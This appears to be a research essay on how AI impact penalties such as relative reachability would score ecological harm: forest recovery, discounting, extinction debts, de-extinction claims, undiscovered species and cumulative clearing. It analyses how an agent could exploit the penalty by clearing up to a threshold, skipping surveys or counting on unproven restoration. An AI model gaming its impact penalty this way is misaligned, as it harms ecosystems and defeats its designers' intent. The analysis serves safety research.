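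In the same comments, Krakovna set the condition that impact measures should need less of this information than teaching an AI what people value in general. That standard seems right for ecology too, since a designer could specify which species matter without solving ethics.

A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* argues that merely running a computer warms the air, which alters later weather. It also changes when people do things, so they meet different people and have different children. In such a chaotic world, any action or inaction makes the exact baseline permanently unreachable. If states are distinguished this finely, an unreachability penalty would be 1 for both felling a wood and walking through it.

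Chaos no longer makes every action look equally bad when many different states can satisfy each goal, as in the meadow example. "A wood with breeding woodpeckers", for instance, can stay attainable even if every twig in it is different.

Ecologists who study recovery have a good working answer to the same problem. *Biodiversity resilience in a tropical rainforest* (Metz, Farwig and colleagues, 2026) compares regrowing forest in Ecuador with 17 plots of old-growth forest. The old-growth plots differ among themselves, so the study counts a regrowing plot as fully recovered once it resembles them as closely as they typically resemble each other. A designer could set the grain of a reachability measure in the same way, by treating ordinary variation among undisturbed sites as no difference. The designer would still have to choose what to compare, and the results from Ecuador show that this choice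 matters a great deal.

### What comes back, and how fast

Metz and colleagues surveyed 62 quarter-hectare plots. Twelve were working pastures or cacao plantations, 33 were forests that had been regrowing for 1 to 38 years, and the rest were old growth. The team sampled 16 groups of organisms, including trees, bees, frogs, bats and soil bacteria. Within 30 years, abundance (the number of individuals) and diversity (the number of species, adjusted for how evenly individuals are spread among them) had recovered to more than 90% of old-growth levels on average. Composition (*which* species are present) had regained only about 75% of its similarity to old growth.

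A forest can regain its usual number of species long before it regains its original mix of species. On former pasture, the median time to recover to 90% of the old-growth value was about 21 years for diversity and 77 years for composition. Composition took about 95 years to reach that level for trees and nearly 300 for ground mammals. An agent whose state description included only the number of species would treat the forest as restored after about two decades, while many old-growth specialists were still missing.

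The longer recovery times are extrapolations, because no regrowing plot was older than 38 years. The landscape was also about three-quarters forest, so seeds and animals did not have far to travel. Metz and colleagues expect recovery to be extremely slow, or to stall, where little forest remains. So in the woodland of 100 parcels, an 80-year recovery is more believable after the first clearing than after the seventieth.

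Worldwide data are less encouraging. *Anthropogenic ecosystem disturbance and the recovery debt* (Moreno-Mateos, Barbier and colleagues, 2017) combined measurements from 3,035 plots in forests, grasslands, wetlands, rivers, lakes and seas. It compared each measurement with a reference value from the site before the damage or from a similar undisturbed site, then calculated the average annual shortfall during recovery, called the recovery debt. The debt was 46–51% for the abundance of organisms, 27–33% for species diversity, and about 30–40% for the cycling of carbon and nitrogen. Sites recovering from hurricanes, included for comparison, had the lowest debts for diversity, carbon and nitrogen.

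The recovery debt measures departure from the reference in either direction, much like the absolute value in the attainable utility penalty. In 1,377 of the 3,816 measurements, recovery started from a value above the reference, as happens when nitrogen builds up in a polluted lake. The researchers treated any excess as harm and converted it into a shortfall. That makes sense for nitrogen, but it means that a debt of 50% in abundance partly reflects sites with too many organisms of some kind.

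Jones, Jones and colleagues (2018) found in *Restoration and repair of Earth's damaged ecosystems* that ecosystems rarely recovered completely. The 5,142 variables measured across their 400 studies began recovery at a median of 10% of the reference value and improved by a median of 2.9% a year. Most of the ecosystems would recover within decades if that rate held, but recovery slowed with time, and sites that had been recovering for longer were no closer to complete recovery than the others. The two worldwide analyses share several researchers and much of their data, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

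Jones and colleagues also found that active restoration, such as replanting, did not consistently produce faster or fuller recovery than just ending the disturbance. This result is tentative because only 16 of the studies compared the two directly. It still bears on the assumption of a "best available policy". If an agent's model predicts that its restoration work will greatly speed up a wood's recovery, this evidence gives us little reason to trust the model.

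Without a discount, clearing a parcel is free only if regrowth is certain, and these data give little ground for that assumption.

### The discount decides

Suppose regrowth is certain and takes 80 years. The old wood's loss of reachability is $1 - \gamma_r^{80}$, which is 0 with no discount ($\gamma_r = 1$), about 0.08 with an annual discount factor of $\gamma_r = 0.999$, and about 0.55 with $\gamma_r = 0.99$. If the agent uses the unreachability penalty with $\beta = 10$, the penalty is 0, 0.8 or 5.5. If clearing the parcel earns the agent 3 units of reward, it clears the parcel in the first two cases but not the third. Only the discount differs between the cases, so the designer's choice of discount determines whether the penalty is large enough to prevent the clearing.

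The effect of the discount depends on the choice of grain. With the recovery times for former pasture from Metz and colleagues, the same formula gives the following losses.

| What has to recover (to 90% of old growth) | Years | No discount | 0.999 a year | 0.99 a year | 0.95 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species diversity, median group | 21 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| Species composition, median group | 77 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
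| Composition of trees | 95 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Composition of ground mammals | 295 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, the loss for the same pasture ranges from 0.19 to 0.95, depending on what the designer wants restored. A heavier discount doesn't solve the problem, because at 0.95 a forest that recovers its species in 77 years scores 0.98 and a permanent loss scores 1, so the agent has almost no reason to prefer slow recovery to none.

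Choosing $\gamma_r$ amounts to choosing the IPCC's "time scale of interest". Reachability halves about every 14 years at 0.95, every 69 years at 0.99 and every 693 years at 0.999. Buhr and colleagues mention two influential studies of climate tipping points that separate a political time horizon of less than a century from an ethical one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. A longer horizon makes an 80-year loss appear more harmless, so a designer who chose the ethical horizon out of concern for distant generations would produce an agent that clears woods more freely. With a discount that halves reachability every 1,000 years, the penalty for clearing the parcel would be only 0.05.

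Buhr and colleagues warn that when scientists call a change reversible on geological timescales, they can imply that the species lost in the meantime are dispensable.

The discount also has to suit the length of a time step. The 2018 experiments used a discount of 0.99 per step, where a step was one move across a small grid. If a farm robot makes decisions daily and keeps that setting, a meadow that takes two years to regrow is 730 steps away and has a reachability below 0.001. The robot would then be penalised almost as heavily for ploughing up the meadow as for wiping out a species. A discount of 0.99 per year is equivalent to about 0.99997 per day.

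### What full recovery leaves out

Moreno-Mateos and colleagues stress that even if the wood recovers completely, a debt builds up before it does. If the parcel recovers in a straight line over 80 years, the loss adds up to 40 parcel-years of old woodland. If the agent farms the parcel for 80 years before recovery begins, the total is 120. But the old wood's reachability is the same in both cases, because it is 80 years away from a bare field whether the field has been bare for one year or for 80.

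How much the *total* penalty grows over those years of farming depends on the baseline. With the inaction baseline, the agent compares its field each year with the wood that would have stood there, so an unreachability penalty adds 0.55 every year, or 44 over 80 years, before any discount on later rewards. With the stepwise baseline, without rollouts, the penalty for clearing the wood is 0.55 and is applied only once. Each year of farming after that delays regrowth by one more year and adds 0.01, or 0.8 over the 80 years.

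The inaction baseline therefore accounts for the interim loss far better, but Krakovna and colleagues advise against combining it with a penalty on reversible changes, because that combination produced offsetting in their Vase test. If a designer follows their advice, the agent is penalized for felling a wood but receives very little further penalty for keeping it felled.

Reachability also depends on what the agent *could* do, so a parcel that could regrow earns the same credit whether or not anyone lets it regrow. Metz and colleagues note that most secondary tropical forests are less than ten years old and that people clear them again at short intervals. Most regrowing forests therefore don't have time to complete the recovery they measured.

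Krakovna and colleagues' variant for large state spaces handles part of the interim loss, though they designed it for another purpose. It replaces the date of arrival with an average over the whole journey:

$$R_{\delta}(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (1-\gamma_r)\,\gamma_r^{\,t}\; \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\delta(s_t,\,y)}\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the state after $t$ steps and $\delta$ is its distance from the target $y$. Suppose the designer sets $\delta$ so that $e^{-\delta}$ equals the share of the old species composition that has returned. Take a forest that starts from nothing, regains 75% in 30 years and keeps approaching 100% ever more slowly, which is the shape of curve that Metz and colleagues fitted. At 0.99 a year the loss is about 0.18. A forest that stayed bare for longer before recovering would score worse, as it should. Without a discount, however, this variant looks only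 at where the forest ends up, and the interim loss disappears again.

No version of the measure accounts for the individual animals that were living in the wood. According to *Animal Harms and Food Production*, clearing native vegetation for farmland kills or drives out most of the vertebrates and invertebrates on the site. Eighty years later the parcel may hold as many woodpeckers as before, but they will be different individuals. Sunstein uses the death of any living creature as an example of an irreversible loss, and in the categorical sense he is right.

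Listing individual animals in each state would capture these deaths, but it would also bring back the chaotic-world problem. Any action that changes which birds mate this spring changes every later generation, so the old list becomes unreachable whether or not the agent has killed anything. If each state lists only population sizes, the deaths disappear from the description once new animals have replaced the dead.

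At that coarser grain, the penalty depends on how long replacement takes. If a deer herd needs three years to recover from a cull, the loss is 0.03 with a discount factor of 0.99 per year, whether the agent shot ten deer or ten thousand. For mice that recover within a year, it is 0.01. The penalty therefore gives the least protection to the animals that breed fastest, which often die in the largest numbers.

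*I Am a Compassionate Conservation Welfare Scientist* describes a common view in conservation welfare that death itself does not harm an animal. On this view, harms are unpleasant experiences such as pain, hunger and fear, which end when the animal permanently loses consciousness, so the manner of death matters a great deal. A reachability penalty doesn't capture this either, because past pain does not change which states the agent can reach. If an agent could remove the deer from a wood by shooting them cleanly or by fencing them off from food until they starved, and the herd would take equally long to return, the penalty would be the same for both methods.

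## Does a reachability penalty register extinction?

A reachability penalty is best suited to extinction. Unlike a cleared wood, a species that is gone everywhere has no recovery time to discount, so the unreachability penalty is 1 for any value of $\gamma_r$. Relative reachability can undervalue the last species in a group, as the three pollinators showed, but it penalizes every loss. Biology also supports treating extinction as irreversible. Davinack and Daniels (2026) argue in *Reconstructing traits, not restoring lineages* that extinction ends a line of descent, and that nobody can recover its history and population-wide genetic variety from a DNA sequence.

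This result holds if the species dies out as soon as the agent acts, the agent can't bring it back, and the agent knew it was there. In real landscapes, one of these conditions often fails.

### Species that die out later

When people destroy most of a forest, some species in the remnant are left with populations too small to last, but these species may take decades or centuries to disappear. Ecologists call them an extinction debt.

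Halley, Monokrousos and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamics of extinction debt across five taxonomic groups*, estimated how quickly such debts fall due. They found more than a hundred studies but could use only 43, which yielded 385 observations of mammals, birds, reptiles, invertebrates and plants. In each, they compared the number of species at about the time of the habitat loss with the number at a later date. In their model, the pace depends on the average number of individuals per species before the loss,

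$$n_0 = \frac{\rho A}{S_0}$$

where $A$ is the area of the remnant, $\rho$ is the density of individuals of all species together, and $S_0$ is the starting number of species. The half-life of the debt is the time until half of it has been paid. It grows roughly with the square root of $n_0$ for every group except invertebrates, where it grows more slowly.

For tropical birds in a remnant of 10 km², the half-life is 351 years, but the first extinction comes in less than ten. In a remnant of 1,000 km², the first extinction comes after about 32 years, and the scaling rule in the same paper implies a half-life of about 2,500 years. Losses slow over time. These figures assume sudden, complete and permanent habitat loss, so regrowth would change them. The starting number of species was also often uncertain. Where a study didn't give one, Halley and colleagues used the total number of species now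 living across all the fragments.

A stepwise penalty without rollouts misses nearly all of this, for the same reason it missed the newts below the dam. Comparing the two futures only at nine steps ahead, as Turner's team did in its tests, might register the first bird extinction if each step is a year, but it would miss most of the rest. The full inaction rollout that Krakovna and colleagues use includes every extinction the agent can predict, but it multiplies the weight of a loss in year $T$ by $\gamma^T$.

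| Extinction | Weight at 0.95 a year | At 0.99 | At 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 (just after the first bird is lost from 10 km²) | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| Year 32 (first bird lost from 1,000 km²) | 19% | 72% | 97% |
| Year 351 (half the debt paid in 10 km²) | about 0% | 3% | 70% |

With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, the penalty for an extinction falls from 5 if it happens immediately to 4.5 if it happens in year 10 and 0.15 if it happens in year 351. In the woodland of 100 parcels, the seventy-first clearing killed off the bird immediately. If the bird instead lingered for 60 years, which is quite plausible, the penalty for its loss would fall to 55% of the original.

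Halley and colleagues describe the delay before extinction as a critical opportunity, because people can still save the species by restoring habitat. That is a reason to discount late extinctions, but it justifies a weight of 3% only if somebody is almost certain to do the restoring. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent itself has no more reason to do it than it had to shut the gate in the deer fence.

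Raising $\gamma$ towards 1 helps less than the table suggests, because Krakovna and colleagues use the same $\gamma$ to discount rewards. Suppose a cleared parcel earns 1 unit a year for ever. That income is worth 100 units at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 at $\gamma = 0.999$. The penalty for an extinction in year 10 barely changes between the two settings, while the agent's gain from causing it grows tenfold. To compensate, the designer would have to raise $\beta$ tenfold or give the rollout its own discount. The second option is mathematically possible and seems better.

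Even then, the rollout protects some kinds of species much less than others. *Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels* (Krauss, Bommarco and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 147 grassland remnants in five European countries and measured how far each had shrunk over roughly 40 years. The number of specialist plants in a remnant matched its past area better than its present area, which is the usual sign of extinction debt, meaning losses still to come. The number of specialist butterflies matched the present area, so most of their losses had probably already happened. The evidence for plants came from pooling the countries, since only Germany showed even a weak sign of the debt on its own. If the pattern is right, a discounted rollout penalizes the loss of the butterflies almost in full and the later loss of the long-lived plants much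 less. The reachability discount had the opposite bias, giving the least protection to animals that breed quickly.

The timing of extinctions also depends on how an agent does its damage. *The rate of species extinction in declining or fragmented ecological communities* (Halley and Pimm, 2023) compares simulations of a sudden loss of habitat, based on forest fragments near Manaus in Brazil, with simulations of a slow decline in numbers, based on British birds. The small fragments lose many species at once and then a few more over a long period. Under the slow decline, extinctions begin at a low rate that later rises exponentially, and ordinary fluctuations may hide the early ones. An agent that reduces populations with a little pesticide each year would therefore cause most of its extinctions late, when the rollout gives them the least weight. If the agent learned its model from the first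 few decades of data, it might not predict them at all.

Agents will also inherit extinction debts that people have already caused. In *Half-millennium evidence suggests that extinction debts of global vertebrates started*, Liao, Peng and Chen (2022) mapped where 4,278 mammal, 6,047 amphibian and 6,120 reptile species live in the world's forests today, then correlated the number of species in each place with its forest cover in every year from 1500 to 1992. The correlation is strong and steady until the mid-nineteenth century and weakens after that, which suggests that today's species still reflect the forests of that time. Protected areas helped forest cover promptly but took much longer to affect the debt. The evidence is indirect, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that methods using past species counts are stronger. They also found no significant signal in tropical and subtropical broadleaf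 forests.

An inherited extinction debt reduces the penalty for wiping out a species. Suppose a frog will die out in ten years if the agent does nothing, and the agent drains its last pond today. The frog is then missing from ten years of the rollout in which it would otherwise have survived. With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, the difference is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 0.10, so the agent receives about a tenth of the full penalty. If the frog had 50 years left, the agent would receive 39%. Conservationists try hardest to save species in this position, and a pond-restoration project might have saved this one.

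### What the agent believes it can restore

Reachability counts any restoration the agent could carry out, such as replanting trees or unblocking streams. This could include recreating an extinct species. If an agent estimates that it has a 90% chance of recreating a species from stored tissue within 30 years, and the discount factor is 0.99 per year, the species has a reachability of $0.9 \times 0.99^{30}$, or about 0.67, after its extinction. The penalty is then about 0.33 instead of 1, and with no discount it is only 0.1. The agent gets this reduction even if it never attempts the restoration, as long as it thinks it could succeed.

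Krakovna and colleagues avoided such optimism in their 2018 experiments. Their agent initially treated every state as unreachable from every other, and revised this only when it observed a transition, so it would not have treated an extinct species as recoverable until it had observed a revival. But an agent managing real land must plan with a model that includes events it has never observed, and part of that model might be based on press releases.

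In the best-known case, the American biotechnology company Colossal Biosciences announced on 7 April 2025 that it had recreated the dire wolf, a large canid that died out in the Americas some 12,000 years ago. According to Davinack and Daniels, the company compared ancient dire wolf DNA with the genomes of living canids, made 20 edits across 14 genes in grey wolf cells, and used the cells to produce clones carried by surrogate mothers. Eleven days later, the IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group responded in *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025) that the three animals were not dire wolves and did not qualify as proxies under IUCN's guidelines on substitutes for extinct species. The group had seen no evidence that the animals differed physically from grey wolves in the way a dire wolf would.

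The company's position has been unclear. Its chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, defended the name "dire wolf" by defining a species by its appearance, but later described the animals as grey wolves (Live Science, *'Our animals are gray wolves'*). Yet Colossal Biosciences' *Colossal Welcomes Two New Dire Wolf Pups* (2026) still uses that name for two more animals, whose births the company announced on 1 December 2026. National Geographic's *What a New Litter of 'Dire Wolves' Reveals About the Future* (2026) reports that the five animals come from the DNA of two male grey wolves, and that the only one with female anatomy can't reproduce. The company would like DNA from about 50 wolves for a breeding population, and it doesn't plan to release any of the animals into the wild.

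Some people do count this as progress towards reversing extinction. *Intergenerational justice, the impending sixth mass extinction, reproduction and advanced biotechnologies* calls the dire wolf the first species from the late Pleistocene on the path to full de-extinction, although it defines de-extinction as making lookalikes that fill the same ecological role. Philip Seddon, a zoologist who chaired the working group behind IUCN's guidelines, told the Science Media Centre that "for now extinction really is forever".

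For a reachability penalty, this argument is about how finely the state description distinguishes between animals. Shapiro told Scientific American that dire wolves share 99.5% of their DNA with grey wolves, while the IUCN specialists stress that thousands of genes separate the two. Both claims can be true. Suppose the designer uses the variant of reachability that gives partial credit for near misses, and sets the distance $\delta$ to the share of DNA that differs. An ordinary grey wolf then scores $e^{-0.005}$, or 0.995, as a dire wolf. The agent would incur almost no penalty for the dire wolf's extinction, even without any gene editing.

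Restoration from preserved tissue is a more serious prospect. Davinack and Daniels accept that a clone grown from a stored cell, or an animal grown from a frozen embryo, has a direct biological link to the lost population. They add that survival becomes hard to distinguish from extinction while such material exists, and that a population restored from cells might carry only a small part of the original genetic diversity.

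The northern white rhino, a subspecies with two living members, both female, is the closest available test of whether extinction can be reversed. The BioRescue Consortium's *New embryo boosts survival chances for the Northern White Rhino* (2026) reports that by April 2026 scientists had produced 39 embryos and made six transfers into southern white rhino surrogates. They had not yet achieved a lasting pregnancy. The consortium notes that human IVF took more than 100 attempts to succeed.

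An agent could infer from that record that further transfers would probably produce a calf. If it starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then observes six failures, Bayes' rule gives a 7/37 chance, or about 19%, that another 30 transfers would all fail. The agent would therefore expect at least one calf with a probability of about 81%, though nobody has yet produced one. If its model treated one calf as a restored rhino population, it would see little harm in losing the two females.

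The IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group warns that talk of reversing extinction weakens the urgency of protecting living species. The group is worried about people, but the formula for a reachability penalty would produce the same effect in an agent. A designer could block it by excluding from the maximum any policy that relies on recreating a species after its last member has died. This rule would be stricter than the synthetic biology policy adopted by IUCN's members, which neither supports nor opposes the technology and leaves decisions to be made case by case (IUCN, 2025). The strict rule still seems right for a penalty, because the designer can relax it if the technology starts to work, whereas an agent that relied on the technology too early could not undo the mistake.

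### Rare, but still present

The two rhinos also show a problem with recording species as present or absent. The northern white rhino counts as present, so such a record shows no loss, even though the animals can't breed naturally. *Extaille*, an explainer on conservation terms, notes that "extant" covers everything from billions of individuals to a single one.

Biologists use the term functional extinction for some of what lies in between, but they don't all define it the same way. *Inferring species extinction from sighting data* repeats the ecologist Ivan Jarić's distinction between populations that no longer contribute much to their ecosystem, very small populations, and populations dying out because they have stopped producing young. *Defining the decline*, a 2025 glossary for research on insects, uses only the last meaning.

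Adding population sizes to the state description is of limited help. If an agent reduces a deer population from 10,000 to 100, the penalty stays small as long as the deer could recover. Because the penalty uses a maximum over policies, it is calculated as if the agent would follow the policy that best restores the herd. The agent may not do so, and a hard winter could kill the remaining 100 deer.

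A graded measure would ask how likely the species is to survive if events take their expected course. Reachability asks how likely the agent could make it to survive. The two come closer together when the agent uses inaction rollouts and averages them over chance. Suppose that a species runs a constant risk $q$ of dying out each year, and that "species alive" is one of the goals on the designer's list, with a value of 1 while it lives and 0 afterwards. The average rollout value is then

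$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k(1-q)^k = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-q)}.$$

| Yearly risk of extinction | Present or absent | Average rollout value, 0.99 a year | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.09 | 0.00003 |

An agent that raises the yearly risk of extinction from 0.1% to 1% receives a penalty of 0.41, before weighting, while every animal is still alive. The penalty has to average over possible futures, because a rollout that follows only the most likely event each year would never include extinction, even at a yearly risk of 10%. The recursive formula that Krakovna and colleagues used for their rollouts assumes a deterministic environment, so a designer can't reuse it here unchanged.

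Graded survival still leaves out some losses. If the deer recover from 100 to 10,000, their numbers and prospects may look as good as before, but they will have lost some genetic variety. That loss is about as irreversible as any in ecology, and a reachability penalty would register it if the state description included genes. A survival probability reflects it only to the extent that inbreeding or poor adaptability makes extinction more likely. It also doesn't measure the species' role in its ecosystem, since a few dozen fenced deer might be very likely to survive a century while having no effect on the wood outside.

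### Species the agent doesn't know about

If an agent's description of a woodland doesn't include a certain beetle, the agent treats the woodland as the same state with or without it. The agent can wipe out the beetle and still register perfect reachability. Krakovna and colleagues' agents had a related limit because they learned reachability only from states they had encountered. Any other state counted as unreachable both before and after an action, so losing it incurred no penalty.

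Most species are probably in the beetle's position. A much-cited paper by Camilo Mora and colleagues, *How Many Species Are There on Earth and in the Ocean?* (2011), estimates that there are about 8.7 million species, not counting bacteria and similar microbes, and that some 86% of them had no scientific description. Other estimates differ widely, mainly because nobody knows how many insects and microbes there are. Some kinds of species are also more likely to be missed. Liao and colleagues note that many species in tropical and subtropical broadleaf forests were discovered only in recent decades, and that these tend to be small animals with narrow ranges. A single clearing can eliminate a species with a narrow range.

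A penalty that covers only known species gives the agent a reason not to look for others. If it surveys a parcel and finds a rare beetle, it incurs a large penalty for clearing the parcel, but it incurs none if it skips the survey. The remedy is to include the possibility of unknown species in the model. If similar parcels each had a 2% chance of containing a species found nowhere else, the agent would receive 2% of the extinction penalty for each unsurveyed parcel it cleared. It would then have a reason to survey, because a survey would show which parcels it could clear without that penalty. The 2% would be difficult to estimate, and the estimate would have to come from places that biologists have searched thoroughly.

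Species that people wrongly believe to be extinct need the same treatment. Biologists usually infer extinction from a lack of sightings, and *Inferring species extinction from sighting data* covers statistical methods for this. An agent that treats the extinction as certain will count no loss from draining the last marsh where the species might survive. If it assigns a 10% chance to survival, draining the marsh incurs a tenth of the full penalty.

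A designer can protect some unknown species by penalizing damage to their habitat, which is much easier to observe. An agent that leaves a wood standing also spares the beetles in it. But the penalty for clearing a parcel is based on the old wood returning in 80 years. If the parcel held the only population of an undescribed beetle, the agent will record a full recovery once the wood grows back, even though the beetle is extinct.

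## Why do many small habitat losses escape a penalty on each action?

An impact penalty scores each action separately, but habitat usually disappears through a long series of actions. In the woodland of 100 parcels, the seventy-first clearing wipes out the bird only because seventy others came before it. People also handle such decisions badly, and their mistakes show what a penalty would have to do better.

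In *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, Odum (1982) applied the phrase "the tyranny of small decisions" to nature. The economist Alfred Kahn had used it about markets, with the example of Ithaca, New York, which lost its passenger trains. Most residents would have preferred to keep the trains, but the service ended because they each traveled by car, plane or bus. Odum argued that coastal marshes were lost in the same way. Between 1950 and 1970, Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland through hundreds of small conversions, although nobody had decided to destroy half of it. Green turtles lost their nesting beaches one by one, while each fisherman took one more turtle. Odum's essay offers examples but no measurements. Researchers in Australia have since measured the pattern in detail.

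### Clearing in Australia

Australia's main national environmental law, the Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act of 1999, applies to each action separately. Anyone whose project is likely to have a significant impact on a threatened species must refer it to the federal government for assessment. Ward and colleagues (2019), in *Lots of loss with little scrutiny*, combined satellite data on forests and woodlands with the ranges of 1,638 threatened species, migratory species and threatened ecological communities. Between 2000 and 2017, people cleared over 7.7 million hectares of potential habitat, more than 93% of it without a referral. The koala lost about a million hectares, or only 2.3% of its potential habitat, while the Mount Cooper striped skink, a lizard, lost 25% of its potential habitat.

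Thomas, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Poor compliance and exemptions facilitate ongoing deforestation*, examined individual clearings of at least 20 hectares in northern Australia. Queensland had 17,993 of them in six years, with a median size of 40 hectares, or about one forty-thousandth of the total area cleared. About 65% of the area was potentially noncompliant with at least one law, usually the national one. The noncompliance is only potential because the researchers assumed that losing 20 hectares of mapped habitat should trigger a referral, then searched public records for one. Every clearing fell under at least one law, but most of the clearing in Queensland was exempt from state law, especially under an exemption for regrowth. Yet 82% of the regrowth cleared under that exemption was on land that had not been cleared for at least 15 years.

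These figures are weaker evidence about small losses than they appear. Thomas and colleagues point out that many of the clearings were large enough to matter individually. Much of the failure also came from people not asking for an assessment, which can't happen with an agent whose software computes a penalty for every action. The projects that people did refer for assessment are a closer parallel to such an agent. The Biodiversity Council's *New study finds EPBC Act assessment decisions are having little effect* (2024) describes research led by Natalya Maitz on projects in Queensland and New South Wales between 2000 and 2015. About half of the threatened-species habitat lost to these projects, 8,176 hectares, was lost to ones that the government had checked and judged unlikely to have a significant impact.

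Parliament amended the law in November 2025. According to the National EPA's *Reforms to land clearing exemptions* (2026), landholders can no longer use an exemption for land uses that predate the Act to clear vegetation that has stood for 15 years, except in forestry operations. They also can't use it within 50 metres of a watercourse, wetland or drainage line in the Great Barrier Reef catchment. The 15-year rule applies directly to the older regrowth that Thomas and colleagues found people clearing. The legal group EDO (2026) judges that the change goes "some way" towards closing the loophole.

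But landholders still decide for themselves whether a clearing is significant enough to refer, and under the regulator's guidance, small-scale clearing of previously disturbed areas needs no detailed self-assessment. In a submission, researchers at the University of Melbourne (2025) objected that the draft law left cumulative impacts out of project-level assessment. The remaining reforms, which Allens' *Federal environmental reform* (2026) lists as due by 1 December 2026, include a ban on "unacceptable impacts" and a system of regional plans. The plans look more promising for this problem than the ban because they cover many actions at once.

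The southern black-throated finch shows how projects that look acceptable individually can be ruinous together. The authorities considered each development in its habitat individually. *Addressing Potential Cumulative Impacts of Development on Threatened Species* (Vanderduys, Reside and colleagues, 2016) reports that the bird's range had shrunk by about 80% in 30 years, and that mining and exploration permits overlapped 56.9% of its remaining habitat. Many permits never lead to a mine, but where companies had submitted detailed plans, the works would affect 42.5% of the permit area.

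One approved mine would affect about 97 km² of the finch's habitat, or roughly 0.6% of the total that Vanderduys and colleagues modelled. The government required the company to compensate with about 309 km² of habitat elsewhere, known as an offset. But less than 43 km² of suitable cleared woodland was available to restore within 16 km of the mine, the farthest anyone had recorded one of these finches moving. Any single company can promise to restore habitat, but there isn't enough suitable land to fulfil all the companies' promises.

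### Small penalties do add up

Under relative reachability, the total penalty doesn't shrink when an agent splits a big clearing into small ones, so the arithmetic doesn't explain why small losses escape. The following result comes directly from the formulas of Krakovna and colleagues.

Suppose that nothing changes unless the agent acts, that every action has a certain outcome, and that there is no reachability discount. If the agent does nothing for a step, the world stays in the previous state $s_{t-1}$, so the stepwise baseline is simply that state. Rollouts make no difference, because every state in them is the same. The penalty for step $t$ is then

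$$d_t = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max\big(R(s_{t-1};s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

Any state that the agent can reach from $s_t$ was also reachable from $s_{t-1}$, because the agent could get there by way of $s_t$. No difference inside the brackets is therefore negative, and we can drop the "max". When we add up the penalties for steps 1 to $T$, every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these cancel:

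$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\big(R(s_0;s)-R(s_T;s)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the penalty for going from the first state to the last in a single action. This is why the penalties for killing the three pollinators one at a time add up to 7/8, the same as the penalty for killing all three at once.

With a reachability discount, splitting can only raise the total. The "max" throws away any step on which a state comes closer, so the losses from the other steps count in full. As long as the world stands still, then, an agent can't reduce its total penalty by working in small steps. (This leaves aside the discount on later rewards, which shrinks late penalties and late earnings alike.)

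### A correct total can be spread badly

The penalty may fail to protect the wood even in this static world. Suppose the agent earns 3 units of reward for each clearing, $\beta$ is 150, and nothing regrows.

If the designer lists a single goal, "bird alive", the first seventy clearings incur no penalty and the seventy-first incurs a penalty of 150, so the agent clears seventy parcels and stops. The scale $\beta$ has to be high because clearing incurs no further penalty once the bird is gone. At $\beta = 10$, an agent that plans ahead would accept a penalty of 10 for the extinction to earn 90 from the last thirty parcels.

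A well-informed agent thus leaves exactly 30 parcels, the minimum the bird needs, so one fire is enough to lose the bird. If each parcel has a 0.1% chance of burning in any year, the chance that at least one of the 30 burns is about 3% each year and 45% over 20 years. The agent receives no penalty when a fire happens, because the fire would have happened whether or not the agent acted that year.

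The designer can improve on this by including fires in the agent's model and averaging its rollouts over chance outcomes. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, the seventieth clearing then gets a penalty of about 0.18 before scaling, because it removes the last spare parcel, and the sixty-ninth gets about 0.13. The agent stops with about 38 parcels standing. Whether that margin is adequate depends on how accurately the agent estimates the fire risk and the bird's threshold, and ecologists rarely know either precisely.

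Tracking the woodland itself to get around this ignorance works worse. If the state is just the number of parcels standing, each clearing removes one of 101 reachable states and incurs a penalty of 1/101, or about 1.5 after scaling. The agent receives a reward of 3 for each clearing, so it clears the whole wood. Its penalties total about 149, as the formula predicts, but its rewards total 300. At any $\beta$ above 303, it would clear nothing.

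If the state lists every parcel separately, the penalty halves with each clearing, as it did for the pollinators. The first clearing incurs a penalty of 75, the second 37.5, and the twentieth almost nothing. The total can never exceed 150, so an agent that plans ahead accepts the early penalties and again clears everything.

| What the agent tracks | First clearing | 70th | 71st | Parcels left at β = 150 |
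|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird alive, no fires in the model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| Bird alive, fires in the model | about 0 | 0.18 | 0.25 | about 38 |
| Number of parcels standing | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Each parcel separately | 0.5 | about 0 | about 0 | 0 |

### What the sum leaves out

Real woods don't stand still, and once they change by themselves, some losses drop out of the total altogether.

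Regrowth removes more of the penalty than any other factor. Without a discount, clearing a parcel that is certain to regrow incurs no penalty, so clearing seventy incurs none either. With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, an unreachability penalty that compares the present wood with the original is 0.55 whether the agent has just cleared one parcel or seventy, because the parcels regrow side by side and the complete wood is 80 years away in both cases. The stepwise version penalizes each clearing separately, but it assumes that a parcel takes 80 years to recover however little woodland is left around it to supply seeds and animals.

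The stepwise baseline also leaves out clearing by other parties, because it starts each year from whatever is standing. If neighbours have cleared sixty parcels, the agent compares its actions with the forty that remain. An agent that tracks the number of parcels receives the same penalty for its next clearing as it would have in an untouched wood. Assessors did much the same when they weighed each new mine against what was left of the finch's range.

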